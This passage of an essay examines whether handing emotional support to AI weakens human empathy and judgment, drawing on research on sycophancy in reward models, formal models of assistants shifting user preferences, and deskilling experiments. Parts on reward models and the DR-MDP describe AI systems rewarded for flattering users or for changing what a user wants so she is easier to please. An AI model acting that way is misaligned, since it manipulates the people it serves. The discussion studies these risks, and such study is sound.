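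Developers might not notice a shift in raters' judgment until the majority changes. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce raters' answers to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. With large panels, a fall in support for option A from 70 to 55 percent would then barely change the results, because A would still win nearly every vote.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested part of this mechanism on publicly available reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. For every prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

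They then had an assistant write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already had, making the result more sycophantic where the model favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction. This is good evidence that biased scores lead to biased behavior, the last link in the chain, though the experiment used questions of fact, which are easier to settle than family quarrels. It doesn't show where the raters' bias came from.

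Their mathematics also shows that replies that agree with the user can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward, if they lose a few by a very wide margin. A minority of raters who firmly reject the worst flattery could therefore partly protect candor.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this. If they are right, systems that learn from their own users have two problems with a user like Ruth, because she is a party to the quarrel and delegation may also have changed her judgment.

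### When the assistant changes what people want

So far the raters' preferences have changed for reasons outside training. An assistant can also change them, and training can reward it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues' *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a formal way to describe this, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards under one fixed rule. A DR-MDP lets the rule change. Applied to an AI companion that comforts Ruth in the evenings, its five parts are:

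- **S, the states of the world.** These might record whether Ruth and her sister are in touch.
- **Θ, the person's possible cognitive states.** A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including beliefs and moods. Here there are two: she wants human company, or she is content without it.
- **A, the actions open to the AI.** The companion can comfort her all evening or stay silent.
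- **T, the transition function.** It gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action. An evening of comfort leaves Ruth content without company, and silence lets the wish return.
- **R_θ, a reward function for each cognitive state.** The same evening can be good by one function and bad by another.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ruth starts out wanting company and in that state values an evening of comfort at −3, because it keeps her from ringing her sister. Once content without company, she values it at +2. Silence is worth 0 in both states. No course of action is best by both reward functions, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. To say which behavior counts as aligned, someone has to choose whose evaluation matters. They compare eight choices:

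| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | What the companion does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth's at each moment | Comforts her, if the period is three evenings or longer | Pays for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Ruth's at the end, applied to the whole period | Comforts her, even for one evening | Her changed self approves the change |
| Initial reward | Ruth's at the start | Stays silent | Locks in her starting preferences, good or bad |
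| Natural shifts reward | That of the Ruth who would have developed without the AI | Stays silent | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how her preferences develop | Stays silent | Rules out welcome influence too |
| Myopic reward | Ruth's, looking one step ahead | Stays silent | Ignores harm that comes later |
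| Privileged reward | That of a reward function someone has declared correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every Ruth she could become must find the result no worse than inaction | Stays silent | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Under real-time reward, the first evening loses 3 points and each later one gains 2, so the total turns positive on the third. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of cases, if a changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged one could, then the best policy over a long enough period is to change her. Looking only one step ahead avoids this, but it fails when the harm is delayed. If the first evening of comfort felt pleasant and Ruth's loneliness grew only afterward, a companion that looked one step ahead would comfort her every time.

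Initial reward is less safe than it looks. Later changes in Ruth earn the companion nothing, but if developers had learned her preferences during a month when she was withdrawn, the companion would keep her withdrawn. Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life.

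Human feedback on language models resembles final reward in their analysis, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. A reply that wins the rater over with flattery therefore gets as much reward as one that deserves approval. However, training on single replies gives an assistant little chance to change anyone's desire for company, so the companion example applies better to systems trained on months of contact with the same users.

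The mathematics can't determine whether the influence is bad. If Ruth craved the company of a violent former husband, all the numbers could stay the same, but most people would instead want the companion to comfort her until the craving passed. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with alternative stories for their own examples. Those examples prove that each notion of alignment can fail, but they are deliberately tiny, so they don't show how often it would.

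### Governing the course of preferences

Most of the notions in the table that avoid harmful influence do so by keeping the companion silent, which makes it useless. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD in particular would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Their alternative, Constructive Alignment, starts from the premise that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so any assistant they use heavily will influence them. It therefore seeks to govern the whole course of a person's preferences over time.

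Their model adds two elements to the DR-MDP. One is the person's beliefs about the world. The other is the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames options or asks for feedback, which they separate from the AI's own actions because designers and institutions control it. The system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not deepen conflict between the person's immediate wants and longer-term commitments.
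- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject the course of events when looking back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that shape her preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

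These rules would let the companion comfort Ruth tonight but not gradually weaken her interest in her sister, which would use up the influence it is allowed and put her wish for relief in conflict with her wish to be close to her family.

The second constraint has the same flaw as final reward. Kanwal and Tran assess endorsement from the person's preferences at the end of the period, and if Ruth no longer misses her sister by then, she would look back contentedly. Bounded influence has to make up for that, and it depends on the baseline used for comparison. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and perhaps a human tutor in education. Choosing a baseline for delegation is awkward because, if Ruth's friends have all handed their comforting to assistants, she would also have drifted away from human company without an assistant, and comparing the two outcomes would hide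 much of the loss.

Kanwal and Tran present Constructive Alignment as a framework for stating the problem. They leave open how to measure preferences, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use, so a developer could not train an assistant with it today.

### The danger of freezing values

Limits on influence could also slow people in adapting their values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero model this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their model, each user has a personal assistant, and the values that suit society keep changing. The assistant's picture of its user lags behind her actual values. Because she relies on the assistant, it pulls her back toward that outdated picture, while her experience pulls her toward the values that now suit her circumstances.

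If society changes at a steady rate, a single user ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull on her, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from experience. With the simulation's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. Raising the pull to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. If the pull stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

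In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their own values, whether or not those values still suit the world. A user may therefore keep trusting an assistant without noticing that both have become outdated, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any mismatch. If institutions follow public opinion, they slow down as well.

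The researchers propose that when a user falls behind, the assistant should reduce its influence on her and update its picture of her faster. This works in the simulation because the simulation specifies which values are best for her circumstances. Nobody can specify this for a real society, and the researchers don't claim that their "optimal" values are morally right.

For delegation, whether fast updating helps or harms depends on why people's judgment changed, but the formulas are the same whatever the reason. If people accept AI-written condolences because they have simply changed their minds, assistants should learn this quickly. If they accept them because they have lost practice, an assistant that still treated writing one's own letters as the norm would help slow the loss. Fast updating would spread the loss, and later ratings would come from people whom the updated assistants had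 influenced.

### Who decides which changes are legitimate

People's values often change for good reasons, as when someone becomes more patient after nursing a parent. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* states that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. Meeting both requirements depends on being able to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

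Human feedback raises this problem even without AI influence, because people's moral choices are not fully stable across repeated tests. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses participants who considered fewer features of a case in later sessions. A system could follow the later choices because they are more recent, or the earlier ones because participants had considered more of the information. The paper points to technical responses such as updating the system's objectives and training that tolerates noisy feedback, but choosing among them requires knowing why the preferences changed.

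One way to detect a change in people's judgment is to look for signs that they feel pushed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real conversations with AI systems, instructs a classifier to identify distorted values. Signs include a user later saying they were "talked into" a moral position, or adopting the AI's moral framing wholesale and then rejecting it. The classifier must answer "Unknown" or "No" unless there is explicit evidence that the AI caused the change. This avoids blaming AI for ordinary changes of mind, but it would miss a user who slowly stopped valuing her friends' company and never regretted it, which is the kind of change to expect if delegating emotional labor to AI erodes human capacities.

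*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It distinguishes satisfying a preference that AI has induced from the flourishing that comes with a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. The last condition is the most useful here because it connects preferences with skills. Suppose Ruth stops writing to bereaved friends and says she no longer sees the point. Her choice deserves considerable respect if she could start again next week. But if she has lost the skill and finds every attempt humiliating, her new preference may partly be her way of accepting that loss. Testing whether people can still do the work unaided would therefore provide evidence about whether their preferences are legitimate, as well as about their skills.

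None of this settles who should judge the change. Users know their own lives best, but their judgment may be what has changed. They could set limits in advance, but might then be stuck with limits they no longer want. Developers already make the decision in practice when they choose raters, write the rating policy and decide how long to keep old comparisons, but they also gain from preferences that keep people using their products. A public body might have less of a commercial interest, but it would be judging what people ought to want from their friends. Dividing the work seems more defensible than leaving it to any one of these groups. Outsiders could measure whether abilities and preferences had changed, and the people affected could then use that evidence to decide whether they minded.

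### Written principles and AI-generated feedback

Developers can also rely less on current raters. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles and an AI system uses them to judge which of two replies is better. Developers can train a reward model on those judgments, much as they would on human choices. Shapira and colleagues say their results support such methods, because explicit rules or oversight by another model might avoid passing on the raters' biases.

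In the example of Ruth's quarrel, one principle might be that an assistant should be fair to people who are not in the conversation. If the judging system applies it properly, it will choose reply A no matter how many people now prefer flattery. The share q then doesn't affect the result, so step 4 fails for that route into training.

Human judgment still enters at several points. People have to write the principles and decide what to do when they conflict, as when fairness to the sister would hurt a user in despair. Halpern and colleagues observe that such a constitution is a product of combining people's preferences, so the problem of aggregation arises again when the principles are written. The judging system also has to apply words like "fair" and "caring" to particular cases, which it learned to do from human writing and often from earlier human feedback. If a growing share of condolences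 and apologies comes from AI, the examples it learns from will change. Finally, people decide whether the results are good enough and when to revise the rules.

Written principles slow this process because they stay the same until someone rewrites them, whereas raters' choices can affect the next round of training. Developers can use the principles as a standard for noticing drift, but fixed principles also risk freezing values, a danger Tomašev and colleagues describe. In an extension of their model, values that developers set for all users act as a constant pull toward the center and make subcultures less distinct, even when the groups have little influence on one another. Such a pull could erode customs of mourning, which differ widely between communities.

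In some fields, developers can avoid the problem by replacing opinion with a check, such as running a program or verifying a proof. They have no comparable check for whether a letter will comfort Tom. The closest would be his own reaction months later, which would take far longer to collect than a rater's choice between two drafts. Training for emotional support will therefore probably still depend on human judgment after other parts of training no longer do.

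## Studies of skill loss when machines take over a task

As long as training depends on human judgment, it matters whether people keep their skills at tasks they hand over to machines. Researchers have looked for skill loss among plant operators, doctors, programmers, students and chess players. None of the tasks studied involved comforting anyone, so the results can support steps 2 and 3 only by analogy.

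### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that human operators of an automated industrial plant still have to monitor it and take over when it fails, and that automation makes them worse at both tasks.

Operators' skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct, like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often.

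Operators also lose track of the situation. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching lacks that feel when the alarm sounds. The alarm usually means something unusual has happened, so an operator whose skills have weakened has to do a job that takes more skill than normal.

Suppose Ruth lets an AI assistant write her messages to Tom for a year, and then he calls her one night in despair. She has to answer at once, without a draft, and she has spent little time thinking about what the year has been like for him.

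Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Raters may be in a similar position if an assistant writes better condolences than they could. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned from manual control, which later generations would not have.

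Her suggested remedy was a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. At one plant, operators already switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there to stop them. But she argues from earlier research and examples, and doesn't say how fast skills decay or which ones last.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of skill loss from modern AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during examinations. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

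The centers switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

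Every center adopted the AI, so there was no comparison group of doctors who went without it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop was larger at the two centers with the highest initial rates, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues list these weaknesses. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

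Another of the study's results is hard to interpret. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is below their rate before the AI was introduced. Randomized trials had found that such systems raise detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

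Critics also disagreed about what the drop would mean if it were real. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practice less of what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI, and suggested that the doctors were waiting for the machine's marks. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses.

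Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did only 18 percent fewer unaided examinations in the second period than in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI left them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. That would resemble empathy offloading more than the slow decay Bainbridge and Vallor describe.

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes work by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors at one center for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even without AI, and the weaker ones stayed the same. This study was also observational, and the team included developers of the AI system. Because the two studies conflict, it is not yet clear whether experienced doctors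 lose this skill.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Randomized experiments avoid many of these problems, although most are short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in all. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the solutions. Those with the chatbot could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

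People who had lost access to the chatbot solved 57 percent of the problems, compared with 73 percent in the control group. They skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent in the control group. Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so the skipping probably reflects unwillingness more than inability.

However, part of the gap may have come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people with a chatbot could reach that threshold without knowing any arithmetic. The exclusions removed 25 percent of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members.

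The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the chatbot appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solved examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did, so that both groups had an interruption. The gap shrank to 6 points (71 percent against 77). It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping (10 percent against 7) was not. For fractions, 6 points is therefore a better estimate than 16.

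A third experiment used reading comprehension questions like those on American college entrance tests. After losing access to the chatbot, people answered 76 percent of the questions correctly and skipped 8 percent, while the control group answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent. Reading comprehension is closer than arithmetic to interpreting a friend's message, but these questions, like arithmetic problems, had right answers.

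In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the chatbot:

| Reported use | Share of AI group | Solved unaided | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | not given |
| Control group, no chatbot | – | 77% | 7% |

The loss appears only among people who asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the chatbot. In the table, those who ignored it scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though both groups worked unaided. They must have differed from the control group in some way that the easy pretest didn't detect, such as determination. People who asked for hints may have differed from those who asked for answers in the same way.

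Bastani and colleagues provide better evidence from a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarizes. They randomly gave some students an ordinary chatbot and others a version that offered hints. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the control group in practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. Those with hints did 127 percent better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

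Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up sooner. Instant answers may change their sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. People who never struggle also don't find out what they can do. Either could happen to Ruth. If an assistant produces a condolence note in ten seconds, spending forty minutes writing her own may start to seem unreasonable. But the experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterward, so they can't show whether the reluctance lasts until the next morning.

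### Learning a new skill with AI

The Polish doctors already had the skill being studied, while the people in many other studies are still learning theirs. Fan argues that the two situations should be measured separately. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title term for a novice who never acquires the skill.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask it.

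Screen recordings showed that participants used the assistant in six ways. Those who let it write or fix their code averaged below 40 percent on the quiz, and those who asked it to explain things averaged 65 percent or more. Each group had between two and seven members, and participants had again chosen for themselves how to use the assistant. In an earlier pilot, about a quarter of the participants used AI although the researchers had explicitly told them not to, which may be better evidence of how tempting it is to use.

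Losses of this kind can last for weeks. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani trained more than 200 chess-club students for 12 weeks on a platform described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. Everyone received automatic alerts at important positions and an explanation after the move. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move. Students with the button improved by 30 percent, and those without it improved by 64 percent. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the gap persisted in tests weeks after training ended.

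Students used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they pressed it every three or four moves. They told interviewers they knew it was bad for their chess. Strong players overused it too, and so did those who played for love of the game, though somewhat less.

Both groups had AI help and both improved, so the experiment shows slower learning rather than a loss of existing skill. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment is still the best evidence here that people keep delegating against their own judgment. Fan cites another lasting difference, from a trial in which 120 students studied with a chatbot or by traditional methods. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

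### Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 5.1 points higher a week later. The essays they wrote without AI at the one-week follow-up were also clearer and more relevant. However, students who had used AI to write for them lost the improvement in essay quality when they no longer had access to it.

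Incentives may explain part of the difference. Contractor and Reyes told students to study as they would for a college assignment and paid them according to their performance. Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee, as did Shen and Tamkin, who also asked people to work quickly. People who expect to need a skill later have a reason to use AI to learn it. The tasks also differed. A chatbot can explain gene editing to someone who would otherwise have to search for the facts.

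In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants solved logic puzzles for a small bonus. In two of the three groups, they could give up part of the bonus to see where one object belonged. In the final round, without help, accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had any. Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did. Those who requested help did worse afterward than those who didn't, but this comparison is not randomized, because participants chose whether to request it.

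These experiments don't refute the others, but they show that using AI for a task doesn't always make people worse at it. The randomized comparison of answers and hints suggests that the effect depends on how much of the work people still do themselves, and the usage patterns in the other studies fit that. By that measure, sending an AI-written note without reading it carries close to the highest risk of skill loss, and heavily revising an AI draft carries much less.

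### How far the analogy reaches

Comforting a friend differs from these tasks in ways that could make a loss more or less likely:

| Task | Right answer | Feedback | Other practice | Reason to make the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | One | Solution shown after a mistake | Rare for most adults | Little, since pay was fixed |
| Programming | Several that work | Error messages | Regular coding, but not with this library | Little, since pay was fixed |
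| Chess | Usually a best move | After each key move and each game | Club games and coaching | Enjoyment, winning |
| Colonoscopy | An adenoma is there or it isn't | Often none after a miss | Regular unaided examinations | Professional duty |
| Comforting a friend | None that suits everyone | Faces and voices in person, polite thanks in writing | Daily conversation | Affection, duty, fear of causing hurt |

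Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge only by using it and finding out how well it worked. Letters of condolence give little of this feedback, because Tom will thank Ruth even if one of her lines hurt him. She may therefore have learned less from writing them than Vallor's argument assumes, and would lose less by giving them up. In conversation, she can see his face fall and try something else. Substitution, which removes the conversation, should therefore take away more of her practice than ghostwriting does. An assistant could supply some of the missing feedback on letters, but people may ask for it at the wrong times. Riedl and Bogert studied data on 52,000 online chess players in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*. The players sought AI feedback mostly after successes, which made their later play worse, although feedback on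 failures improved it.

Condolence letters have no right answer, so any decline in skill is harder to notice. A programmer whose code crashes knows something is wrong, but if Ruth's letters become blander, nobody will tell her, and she may come to think condolences are supposed to sound like that.

Ruth gets far more everyday practice at dealing with people than most adults get at fractions, which supports the skeptics. But if the Polish doctors did get worse, it happened while they were still performing hundreds of unaided examinations, so regular practice may not protect people who have stopped trying as hard.

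Liu's results probably overstate how readily Ruth would give up, because she cares about Tom far more than the participants cared about fractions. Her affection may still not be enough to keep her trying, since the chess students cared about chess and pressed the button anyway.

The closest parallels to step 2 are the skipped problems and the growing use of the chess button, which both suggest that easy help can reduce effort. The chess follow-up and the 45-day test offer some support for step 3's requirement that the loss last. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people learning something new, so it applies better to teenagers than to someone Ruth's age. Only the colonoscopy studies followed experts, and their results conflict.

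Step 3 also requires the loss to extend to judgment. Shen and Tamkin's quiz bears on this because it asked people to assess code but not to write any. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The group without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to recognize mistakes. If emotional skill works similarly, people who have never written a clumsy condolence may be worse at spotting one in an assistant's draft. But the gap was smallest on questions about what a piece of code does, so some kinds of judgment may depend less on having done the work.

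Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Developers could test their raters the same way, but AI researchers have shown little interest in deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on the subject.

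## Experiments on offloading and practising empathy

Few people feel a duty to solve fraction problems, so the fact that people skipped them after a few minutes with a chatbot is weak evidence about how they would treat a grieving friend. Psychologists have also run experiments on empathy. Some test whether people offer less empathy when an AI can supply it, which bears on step 2. Others test whether practising with an AI makes people better at expressing empathy.

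### Why people avoid empathizing

People would have little reason to offload empathy if it took no effort. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) introduced the card-deck task that Scheffer and colleagues later used, in which people choose between empathizing with a photographed stranger and merely describing them. Across 11 studies, 1,204 people chose to empathize about 36 percent of the time. Avoiding empathy generally saved them no time, because a timer kept them on each picture whichever deck they chose, and nobody asked them for money or help.

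Distress doesn't explain the avoidance, since people avoided sharing the feelings of happy strangers about as often as those of sad or angry ones. In two of the studies, participants could describe either how a picture made them feel or how it would make another person feel. They chose the other person's feelings only 30 percent of the time in one study and 34 percent in the other, so they weren't simply avoiding emotion.

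Participants rated empathizing as harder and more unpleasant than the alternative, and thought they were worse at it. Those who found it harder chose it less often, though the correlation was modest (−.23). The odds of choosing empathy also fell by about 2 percent with each picture, or by more than half over 40 pictures.

Confidence influenced people's choice to empathize more than effort did. In two experiments, Cameron and colleagues gave people invented feedback after a practice round. Those told that they were better than 95 percent of others at describing faces but only average at empathizing chose empathy 22 percent of the time in one experiment and 33 percent in the other. Those told the reverse chose it 48 and 51 percent of the time, so they no longer avoided empathy.

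An AI assistant might raise or lower people's confidence. If Ruth compares her own halting note to Tom with the assistant's fluent paragraph, she may decide she is bad at this and stop trying. Praise from an AI coach might instead encourage her to write more. The feedback in these experiments came from the researchers and concerned photographs, so neither effect is established for AI.

How easy the alternative is also seems to affect whether people choose to empathize. In *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, 296 Americans chose to empathize 34 percent of the time when the photograph showed one person, but 53 percent of the time when it showed a group. On a five-point scale, they rated empathizing as about equally hard in both cases (3.56 and 3.46). The alternative was to describe the photograph, which took more effort for a group than for one person (3.30 against 2.74), so avoiding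 empathy saved them less work with groups. An AI assistant, by contrast, makes avoiding empathy very easy. The group photographs also showed a wider range of expressions, which may explain part of the difference in participants' choices.

Some newer results cast doubt on the role of effort. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* compared people who had injuries to a brain region involved in emotion with 24 healthy participants. The healthy participants rated empathizing as clearly harder than describing, but their ratings hardly predicted their choices (a correlation of −.09). Scheffer and colleagues also found no significant link in a small study. Both studies could easily have missed a correlation of −.23, which takes roughly 150 people to detect reliably. Still, a correlation that size leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

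Bohn reports in *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* that people also avoid compassion, a warm concern for someone who is suffering, when it feels like a lot of effort. But participants had no particular obligation to the strangers in these photographs. *Empathy at the Gates*, a review of research on empathy and moral decisions, notes that people accept the burdens of empathizing more readily for their own relatives. Ruth would probably think about Tom's feelings much more often than 36 percent of the time. The experiments apply better to her messages to a colleague she barely knows.

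### Four studies of empathy offloading

In *Go Cry to GPT*, Madhulika Shastry and Kurt Gray tested directly for empathy offloading in four preregistered studies, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting data.

| Study | What differed between participants | What Shastry and Gray found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How capable of empathy they already thought AI was | Those who rated AI as more capable offloaded more empathy to it |
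| 2 | How capable of empathy the researchers led them to think AI was | Making AI seem more capable increased offloading |
| 3 | Whether they learned that a person had received emotional support from a language model | They became less willing to empathize with that person and did less to take the person's perspective |
| 4 | The same as in study 3 | They became less willing to empathize and offered fewer empathic responses |

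In a conference abstract of *Go Cry to GPT*, Shastry and Gray add that participants asked fewer empathic questions, were less inclined to help and spent less time comforting others. Their published abstracts give the direction of each result but no sample sizes or effect sizes. Ruth might shorten her texts to Tom by one sentence or stop writing altogether, and both would count as offloading.

The first study can't establish causation, because people who dislike comforting others may persuade themselves that a chatbot does it well. The second study addresses this problem by changing participants' beliefs about AI, which changed their offloading. The last two studies are closer to ordinary life, where someone might mention that he has been talking to a chatbot at night. They also measured what participants did, which matters because people can easily say they are willing to do something without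 meaning much by it.

These results support the first assumption behind *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, that people withdraw empathy when they think an AI can provide it. They are also the most direct evidence for step 2, but only for the part about willingness, because the participants presumably knew how to comfort someone as well after the experiment as before.

### Less effort for someone already comforted

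There is a more innocent explanation for the last two studies. If Tom told Ruth that his brother had sat with him all evening, she would probably worry less and write a shorter message. She might call another friend who had nobody. Most people would consider that sensible, and it doesn't suggest that Ruth has become less caring.

People might make less effort to comfort a grieving man who has talked to a chatbot because he needs less comfort, or because something about AI discourages them. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell participants, at random, that he had talked to a chatbot, to a friend or to nobody. Equally little effort after the chatbot and the friend would point to the first explanation, while less effort after the chatbot than after the friend would point to the second. Shastry and Gray's abstracts mention no comparison with human support, so the published results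 fit both.

The second study is harder to explain by need because, as Shastry and Gray describe it, the researchers changed how capable AI seemed, not how much comfort anyone had received. Participants may have left the comforting to AI because it seemed able to do it, without checking whether it had. Bystanders at an accident often behave similarly when other people who could help are present.

People may also overestimate how much a chatbot has helped someone. Recipients tend to feel less heard once they know a message came from an AI, so a person who has confided in a chatbot may still want to hear from a friend. In that case, the friend would be mistaken to make less effort, even if the motive was reasonable.

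Allocating comfort sensibly could still reduce practice, because nobody practises comforting when a chatbot does it. Chatbots are available to everyone at every hour, so people might come to assume that a friend in trouble has already had some comfort. People in general could then do less and less comforting, even if each decision to hold back were reasonable.

Testing whether holding back becomes a habit would require bringing participants back a week later and introducing them to a different person who had not talked to an AI. The abstracts contain no mention of a later measurement or a second person. Their warning that empathic AI "risks fraying the ethical and emotional commitments" between people is therefore a prediction about step 3, which the studies did not test.

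It is also plausible that someone who lets a chatbot comfort one person may have more patience for the next. In Cameron and colleagues' experiments, people grew less willing to empathize the longer they went on. Hospice nurses and hotline volunteers, who comfort people all day, would be good subjects for testing whether offloading some of that work preserves their patience.

### Practicing with a simulated partner

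Lend an Ear is Kumar and colleagues' experiment on AI coaching. In it, 968 American adults each had three text conversations of about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which played someone with a personal or workplace problem.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One practiced without any feedback, going straight from each conversation to the next. Another watched two videos, lasting 92 seconds in total, in which a human expert explained how to respond. A third received written feedback from an AI coach that had read their conversation and would answer questions about it. The last group got both the videos and the coach.

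GPT-4o then scored every conversation on three helpful and three unhelpful behaviors that the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers combined these scores into an overall score.

| Group | Reliably improved | Reliably declined | Average effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 2.9% | 1.6% | – |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.55 standard deviations |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 standard deviations |
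| Videos and AI coach | 26.3% | 0.4% | 1.26 standard deviations |

A participant "reliably improved" if their score rose by more than measurement error would plausibly explain. Nearly four in five people with the AI coach did not meet this strict standard, although the group's average score rose considerably.

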